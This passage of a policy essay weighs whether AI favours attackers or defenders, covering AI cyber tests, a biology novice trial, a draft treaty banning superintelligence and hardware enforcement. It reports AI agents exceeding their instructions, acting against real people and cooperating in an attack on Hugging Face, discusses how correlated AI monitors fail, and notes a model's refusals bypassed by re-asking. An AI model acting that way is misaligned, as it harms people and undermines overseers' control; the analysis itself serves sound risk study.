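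The model has one attacker and one defender, but the same reasoning applies to more. Suppose each attacker and defender finds a random 50 of the 100 flaws. Ten attackers would together know almost all of the 50 that a single defender missed, but ten defenders who shared their results would together miss only about one flaw in 1,000. Wide distribution could therefore help defenders more than attackers, if defenders share what they find and act on it.

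This pattern appears only where a defender can eventually cover every way in. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is probably an exception. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, and the defender fires one at each missile, one missile in ten gets through on average. Ten missiles produce one hit and 1,000 produce 100, so attackers gain when both sides build more. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result isn't evidence that defence will win in biology.

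*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a later, less encouraging model of AI in cybersecurity. In this model, attackers can use AI to reduce the value of a defender's AI, and a defender with more AI has more value to lose. A defender that starts with an advantage can lose it as it invests more in AI.

Many defenders also invest very little in security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the favourable result assumes companies will spend money on security. Leading technology companies probably will, but an attacker who spends something will beat a defender who spends nothing, however the balance changes at higher levels of spending.

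*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side has the advantage overall, because the right policy is to help defenders either way. That is good advice for a government deciding what research to fund, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights still needs to estimate which side has the advantage, because helping defenders afterwards may not be enough.

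### Cyberattacks in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete by itself, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that its estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The trend for the hardest tasks is uncertain, though, because the test includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more.

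AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. In May it used two small, undefended networks, and the model started with access to them. A late version of Mythos Preview took over one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. AISI then spent five months building a better-protected network called Zero Energy, with no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

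AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, so the cost would stop few people with access to the model from trying something similar.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that no person or AI responded to the intrusion, although the network had some automatic protection. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and, through a configuration mistake, gave them a better starting position than intended. The network was small, it had no real users, and its patches were out of date.

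Other features made the result an underestimate. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A model with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might do more. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations defend their networks, cautions that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

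The test was run with the safeguards off, so it is a poor guide to what customers can do with the public versions of these models. It is a better guide to what would happen if somebody published the weights of an equally capable model, because users could then remove the safeguards.

Attackers are using AI outside the laboratory too. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. In late November an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, although investigators were still working.

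IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's view that the AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would predict this for organisations that have spent little on defence, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

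Most reported cyberattacks are still far from national emergencies. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The figures stop just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### Finding a flaw and repairing it

Defenders use the same models to look for flaws. By May 2026 they had reported significant advances to AISI, and the NCSC had published advice on using the models this way. AI systems can also repair flaws. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43.

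However, a flaw remains dangerous until somebody installs the repair. If AI reveals the same flaw to both sides at the same time, the attacker can start using it at once, while the defender has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing important and install it on every affected machine. Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days" and to disconnect old systems that they cannot patch or monitor. A large bank might manage this, but a small hospital may depend on equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates, and may be unable to treat patients if it switches the equipment off.

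Zuckerberg's claim that universal access would let everyone repair their systems is therefore only partly right. A model can give a small organisation much of the skill of a security team, but not permission to change a supplier's software or the money to replace old machines. Haigh says that none of his advice is new and that the tools to protect the country already exist. If organisations have ignored cheap and well-known precautions for years, a better model may not be enough to make them act.

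### A laboratory trial with novices

Scores on written biology tests may exaggerate how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together represented much of the work of producing a virus. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

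The trial's main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI helped people finish the whole sequence.

The trial also couldn't rule out a large effect. So few participants succeeded that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but the tasks turned out to be so hard that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

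Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But they planned this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers checked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

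The trial differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder in these respects. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and could not ask an expert for help. An attacker with some scientific education might benefit more from AI than a novice, because he would be better at recognising wrong answers and asking useful questions.

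It would also be a mistake to apply the result to the models of late 2026. They may be much more capable than models that helped very little in the summer of 2025, and people may have learned to use them better. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. But advances in hacking do not show that AI has improved as much at guiding laboratory work, since hacking happens entirely on computers. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" cyber risks, which the trial neither confirms nor refutes.

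### Patches and vaccines

A software company can often fix a flaw within days and send the patch to millions of customers at almost no extra cost. Protecting people from disease takes longer. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European approval. Covid vaccines took less than a year under emergency rules, but factories still had to make billions of doses and nurses had to inject them. Improving ventilation in buildings is also slow, because somebody has to visit each one.

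In biology, having a better model may not protect defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an excellent protein-prediction model that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. Defenders also can't rely on superior AI if model performance in their field reaches a ceiling, so that better models bring little advantage. The outcome then depends on whether attack or defence is naturally easier in that field.

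Biology also gives defenders some advantages. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, as the trial's low success rates suggest, while someone who attacks a network may need only a computer. Each physical step gives the police or a supplier another chance to notice. Biological attacks may therefore be much rarer than cyberattacks and fail more often.

But a successful attack could be far worse. In the example with 1,000 holders, defences reduced the yearly chance of a successful attack to about 1%. Society can probably tolerate that risk if the attack only forces a large company to restore its computers from backups. But if it causes a pandemic that kills 10 million people, a 1% chance amounts to 100,000 expected deaths a year.

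The contrast between patches and vaccines has exceptions. Some old industrial equipment is as hard to repair as a building, and air filters can protect people from a virus that nobody has identified yet. Defenders in biology still have to do more of their work before an attack, so they need warning that a dangerous capability is coming. A general model can also contain information about both cybersecurity and biology, so a developer who publishes its weights to help network defenders also publishes whatever it contains about pathogens, unless the developer has managed to remove it.

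### AI systems as checks on one another

Defenders might also get help from AI systems that check one another, as Zuckerberg hopes. People cannot review everything a fast AI does, but another AI might be able to. If one company's system tried to take over other people's computers, the systems protecting those computers could detect and resist the attempt. Rival owners would have reason to look for faults in one another's models.

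Shared flaws would greatly weaken these checks. If five monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions, and they fail independently, all five will miss only about one dangerous action in 3,000. If they all miss the same actions, the five together will miss 20%, just as one monitor would.

Widely distributed AI systems can still be similar. A thousand organisations might all adapt the same few open-weight models, and developers often train on similar text or on one another's outputs. The number of independently developed models therefore matters more than the number of people or organisations that hold them. Concentrating AI in two or three companies also leaves little variety among systems.

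AI systems might also cooperate with one another against people's wishes, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. During an AISI cyber test, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector in which agents did things their operators had not intended. These cases show that agents can exceed their instructions, but not that agents from rival developers would work together against their owners. Rivals do sometimes cooperate, though, when they gain more from a secret agreement than from exposing each other.

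The Zero Energy results are weak evidence on whether one AI could restrain another, because the network had no AI defender to investigate and respond. In May, AISI said it planned to add active defences to its tests. A fair test would put equally good models on both sides and require the defending one to keep the company's normal services running.

That requirement would make the defender's job much harder. If a network records a million actions a day and the defending AI wrongly flags one in 1,000, the network's owner will get 1,000 false alarms a day. The owner can make the AI less sensitive, which means missing more attacks, or let it block suspicious activity without waiting for a person. But an AI that can shut down parts of a network by itself could do a great deal of damage if it made a mistake or had aims of its own.

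## What enforcing a ban would take, and who would hold that power

If defenders can't keep up with every new kind of attack, governments could try to stop anyone from building the most dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues prefer this because they expect AI to produce at least one weapon that is cheap to use and too hard to defend against. Their draft treaty is the most detailed published design for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and it would give the United States and China most of the power to enforce it.

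### What the treaty would ban

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so inspectors would presume that any unauthorised training run above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. They would only have to establish how much computation a developer had used and whether the developer had permission.

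Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They therefore limit computation and chips, measuring the chips in H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, on site |
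| Training above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

Companies could keep running the models they already have. Further training would face a separate limit because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and published the weights of many of them. Governments could not recall the published copies, but they might prevent large changes to them.

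A developer who wanted approval for a run would have to show inspectors all the code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. A new international technical body would monitor the run and could pause it if the model seemed dangerous.

Each country would have 120 days to find its large chip clusters, move them to declared sites and register every chip in them. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

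At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. They could also require slower connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If none of this gave them enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The treaty would also restrict research, since better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. Where the treaty prohibited research outright, nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information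 secret from the moment somebody produced it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

### What would happen to violators

A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a site the other country had not declared. The United States and China would form a council that could order more monitoring, make a violator give up its chips or call for sanctions.

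If these measures failed, or there was no time for them, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facility. That member would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

Members could also enforce these rules against countries that stayed out of the treaty. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

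No major government is close to accepting such terms. The short *Summary* (2026) of the draft from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, suggests that the United States and China might start by promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure. They could then notify each other of large training runs and test ways to verify limits before agreeing to any. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that its writers are not well versed in international law and expect the work to be split among several treaties.

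### Why governments would start with chips

Software is easy to copy and hide, but advanced chips are not. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. A few inspectors at the right factories could therefore count nearly all new AI chips.

Large data centres are also easy to spot because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s is far lower, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, police work and informants.

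The limit is so low because 16 H100s would take about two years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, which is slow enough to discourage most people from trying it in secret. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today, the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, will need only about 4 × 10^23 in three years. The treaty would then no longer ban the training run outright.

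| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 20 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 6 times | 5 × 10^22 | 5 weeks |
| 60 times | 5 × 10^19 | Less than an hour |

How fast the computation needed to match past models is falling is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, nearly two years of progress at the slowest of these rates. The trend also may not apply to the particular abilities that make a model dangerous.

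Progress might slow under a ban. The estimates come from years when researchers got more computing power every year and could work on whatever they liked. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who could no longer run large ones would struggle to tell which ideas were good.

If efficiency did keep tripling every year, the treaty would have to lower its limit on unmonitored chips just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to 0.6 after three years and 0.2 after four. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so after four years the limit would be about one home computer. Without restrictions on research, governments would therefore eventually have to monitor people's own computers. Scher and colleagues say this would be morally undesirable even if it were possible, and it is one of their main reasons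 for restricting research.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who helped write the treaty, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He lists 15 developments that might prevent this and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse. Governments could overcome an AI company's lobbying or change their minds about admitting inspectors. Recovering chips that had spread across the world, or ending a society's dependence on AI, would be difficult. Progress in training methods or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

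A dangerous model is hard to eliminate once it has been trained. Even if training took 100,000 chips, somebody could run the model on a few and carry its weights on a portable drive. A government that deleted every copy would have no way to prove to a rival that it had.

The treaty's lenient treatment of existing models therefore depends on those models being fairly harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought they were. Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over the best-protected network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. If today's models are already too dangerous to run freely, inspectors would have to check both how developers train new models and what people use existing ones for, which could mean reading users' requests. A later ban would therefore give its enforcers more power over ordinary users.

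Barnett recommends some steps that would keep a ban possible without imposing one. Governments could require new chips to report their location, keep chip-making in a few countries and make AI companies disclose dangerous capabilities. They could also discourage sales of chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This last measure would concentrate power even if no ban ever followed, because a university that rents its chips depends on a company that can cut it off.

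He wants governments to act early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. That is a good reason for modest precautions such as counting chips, but a weaker one for burdensome measures, because by that reasoning waiting would always be too risky, whatever the evidence.

### What inspectors could and could not check

Research would be harder to police than chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) discusses 28 methods governments could use, some of which do not work yet. He cites a finding that about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The treaty would let anyone own twice that much without monitoring, and he knows of no way to find every such cluster.

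Governments could keep track of many of the people able to advance frontier AI, because there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Most of these people would also obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

He thinks spies and whistleblowers would be the best way to discover secret projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, anonymity and asylum for their families. An American programme that rewards people for reporting financial crimes has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At companies that had declared their work, AI could review the code and report only suspected violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. This would work only if the company could not deceive the AI and the AI would not help the company cheat.

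Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Today a secret project needs skilled researchers as well as chips, and any of them might expose it. If AI becomes able to do the research, the project will need only chips and a few trusted people. Whistleblowers would then be less likely to expose secret projects, just as those projects became more dangerous. Scher sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism about verification and does not predict whether it would succeed.

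### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing or possessing biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

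The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent organisation with its own inspectors. Members declared 97 factories that had made chemical weapons, and Scher and colleagues note that most have since been verifiably destroyed. By July 2023, inspectors had also confirmed that every declared stockpile had been destroyed.

Inspectors can do less about weapons that a country doesn't declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons after that. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, but Scher observes that none ever has. A government that asked for one might have to reveal what its spies knew, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

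The two treaties differ in more than their inspections. By the 1990s most armies had lost interest in chemical weapons, so their governments gave up little by joining. Biological research also needs less space and looks more like ordinary medicine. Still, the comparison suggests that inspectors are good at confirming that a country has done what it promised, but much worse at finding what it has hidden.

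Inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence could visit and count large data centres, as they can chemical weapons factories. A small group testing new training methods would be harder to inspect, as a biological laboratory is. Cheating would also be more tempting than it was with chemical weapons, at least for a government that believed it could control a superintelligence.

The AI treaty borrows its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes them easier to block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-country council votes against it. Under the AI treaty, the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block inspections of its own territory. They could still spy on each other, and a refusal would look suspicious. But the Soviet Union's rivals already suspected it of having a weapons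 programme in 1979, and it still kept the programme going for another decade.

### What the enforcer could do

The organisations enforcing the ban would know where almost every powerful AI chip was and could have many of them switched off. They could read private code, question scientists and track where they worked. Scher warns that governments could misuse such methods for surveillance or political repression. For instance, a government could accuse an opponent of forbidden research and search her computers, and few outsiders could judge whether the accusation was true.

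The power to use force would be the most dangerous. A single member could attack another country on "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over suspected weapons programmes that inspectors never found. Under the AI treaty, the council could rule an attack unjustified only if all its members agreed, so neither the United States nor China could be found at fault without its own consent.

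Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This argument will not persuade readers who think nobody could control a superintelligence. For them, the case for the ban depends on the danger to humanity.

A better reason to fear the enforcer less than the owner of a superintelligence is that the enforcer would depend on people who could refuse its orders, and a ban would stop AI from becoming capable enough to replace all of them. But AI within the ban's limits could still analyse everything the inspectors collected, and those people could no longer restrain the enforcer if it secretly built the AI it denied to others.

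### Approval by several states

The simplest safeguard is to require several states to approve any use of the enforcer's powers. The treaty requires approval from only two, the United States and China. Each would prevent the other from training a large model openly, but nobody could prevent them from acting together. They could exempt a joint project from the limits or amend the treaty without the other members' agreement. Scher and colleagues leave room for more countries on the council, though they think a small council could respond faster.

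In a hypothetical example, each state independently has a 20% chance of going along with an abusive order and a 10% chance of blocking a justified one.

| Approvals required | Abusive order passes | Justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring four approvals out of five would be better than two out of two, because it would take four states rather than two to misuse the power, and two rather than one to block a decision. But allies often vote together, and if the five states belonged to two firm alliances, they would provide little more protection than two states. The rule could also vary with the decision. A training run can usually wait if states disagree about it, so each state could have a veto. A veto over inspections is more dangerous because it protects states that cheat. None of these rules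 would help citizens if every government on the council wanted the same power over its own people.

### Chips that enforce the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building some of the enforcement into the hardware. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could monitor everything going in and out of the chip. This processor could certify that a company had trained a model with less than the permitted computation, without revealing anything else about the model. If somebody tried to open the case, the processor would erase the secret keys that prove its certificates are genuine, and it could also destroy the chip.

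Such chips would remove one reason for countries to refuse inspections, because a rival could check the result without seeing any secrets. But somebody has to write the rules, and the hardware would make them harder to break whether or not they were fair. Petrie and colleagues say the rules could be written by anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. The second processor might also need an update every three months or so to keep the chip working, so whoever issued the updates could switch off other people's AI by withholding them. The permits that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would give their issuer the same power.

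Rival states would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two hostile blocs could each make a checking processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Neither bloc could then cheat by hiding a flaw in its own processor. They think this might raise the extra cost of each device from, say, 5% to 10%.

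Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If a factory had sabotaged 1,000 of them, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 100 sabotaged devices it would be about 10%, and with one it would be 0.1%. An illegal training run would need many compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief might need only one to steal a powerful model. Sampling would therefore do more to prevent illegal training than theft.

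None of this is ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is possible but expect early versions to be less secure. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist a capable government. Until then, inspectors would have to visit the data centres.

### Powers that expire

Chip permits that expire make the enforcer stronger. Having the enforcer's own authority expire every few years does the opposite, because the members can refuse to renew it or demand changes first.

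The treaty makes little use of the second kind. An emergency change by the technical body's director would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, but the treaty itself would last indefinitely. Its members would meet every three years to review it, but only the council could change it. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for not setting an end date, because if everyone knew when a ban would end, companies and governments would stockpile chips and prepare to race.

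Governments could limit the enforcer's power by letting it expire while the ban itself stayed in force. For example, the authority to search private laboratories might lapse after three years unless national legislatures renewed it. If they didn't, the ban would be harder to enforce for a time, but training above the ban's limit would still be illegal.

### No exemption for governments

A ban that closed private laboratories but exempted the state would create the monopoly it was meant to prevent. A president could keep an advanced system for his own use while the police shut down anyone who might build another to check it.

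The treaty has no general exemption for governments, which would have to obey the same limits as companies. But it allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, including less access for foreign inspectors, because armies and intelligence agencies would refuse to open all their data centres. A government would be most likely to hide a project at those sites. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

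A stricter rule would require inspectors to examine military clusters at least as thoroughly as commercial ones. Governments would find this hard to accept, although the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear weapons sites despite deep mistrust. Sealed chips might eventually make inspections easier to accept, because a government could use them to prove that a military computer had not trained a large model and still keep the computer's other work secret.

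Foreign inspectors could also protect citizens from their own government. If an American president ordered a secret project, Chinese inspectors might have a stronger motive to expose it than officials whose jobs depended on him. But under the treaty the inspectors would report to the council, which could keep the matter private or settle it with the president in exchange for something else. Citizens would be safer if inspectors also had to report violations to the legislature and courts of the country they were inspecting.

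## Proposals that combine limits with sharing

A ban on superintelligence needs a powerful enforcer, while no one can recall a dangerous model once it is openly released. Several proposals try to avoid both problems by restricting the step their authors consider most dangerous and sharing the rest. Even Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does this to some extent, since it would let people keep the AI they already have. Other plans delay the spread of each new capability until defenders are ready, reward countries for not building frontier AI, or have several governments control it together.

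### Delay, then diffusion

In April 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued for delay in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks. But she thinks trying to keep such AI from them indefinitely would be oppressive and ineffective.

Toner's reason is that any given AI ability gets cheaper over time, which would also make a lasting ban harder to enforce. A rule about the largest training runs can stay narrow, but a rule meant to stop novices from ever getting AI help making smallpox has to cover more people and machines every year. Toner imagines a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil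 contains traces of uranium.

Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do. Software companies can build the newest models' capabilities into defensive products, and governments can stockpile protective equipment, screen DNA orders and plan how to recover from a large cyberattack. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) had already made a similar case for adaptation, arguing that limits on who develops and receives AI become less feasible as developers multiply and also block beneficial uses.

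Developers can lengthen a buffer by waiting longer to publish open versions, and forecasters can lengthen it by recognising a capability earlier. Three months' extra warning and a further three-month delay in publication would together double a six-month buffer.

Toner admits that this may not be enough if AI advances very quickly. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every two months and each takes six months to prepare for. Defenders would always be working on three at once. If progress became three times as fast, they would be working on nine, probably with less time for each. A new technique could also make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner doesn't claim that adaptation would protect people from AI that escapes control. People have often adapted to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have never adapted to machines more capable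 than themselves.

### Early access for defenders

In 2026 AI companies began to create such buffers deliberately. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work before any wider release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

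This kind of buffer ends when someone publishes an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI estimated that leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 fairly short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

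The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt at the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. It occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again.

If the lag stayed the same, anyone could download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. Since Astra could take over AISI's best-protected test network, that would leave many organisations exposed. However, AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later test by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping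 with attacks. Open models may therefore take longer than seven months to catch up, but when they do, attackers will probably face few restrictions.

A few months may be long enough for a browser company to repair a flaw and update most of its users' computers, but not for a hospital with outdated equipment. Early access therefore helps organisations that already have good security teams the most, unless those organisations also fix software that everyone else relies on. AISI's figures cover only hacking, so they can't be used to estimate how long a buffer would last for biological weapons.

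### Who chooses the defenders?

A private company that gives some organisations early access also decides who must wait, which gives it considerable power over other people's security. It may choose large banks and software companies over small hospitals, foreign governments and its own competitors, and it doesn't have to explain why.

Letting the government choose might not be much fairer. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that a review process with unknown standards and contested legal authority could reward companies for good relations with officials as much as for safety. It adds that controls on release don't address some of the most serious future risks, which may come from what companies do with their models internally.

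Early access does not address that problem, because the developer keeps the unrestricted model. Such exclusive access is one of the plotters' main advantages in the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe. Public criteria and a right of appeal would make the choice of defenders fairer. To limit the developer's power, someone outside the company would also have to see how its staff use the model.

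### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known agreement to trade restraint for benefits. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the IAEA. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and countries able to help them develop it promised to do so. The treaty also recognised five nuclear powers, which promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

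The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons and that a similar treaty would not restrain AI. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But only nine countries have the bomb now, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty. The NPT was not the only reason for this restraint, because many countries also relied on American protection or found the bomb too expensive. The treaty's five recognized nuclear powers have done less to keep their promise to pursue disarmament, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

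The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* notes that enforcing the bargain also required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. It argues that enforcement worked at least partly because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

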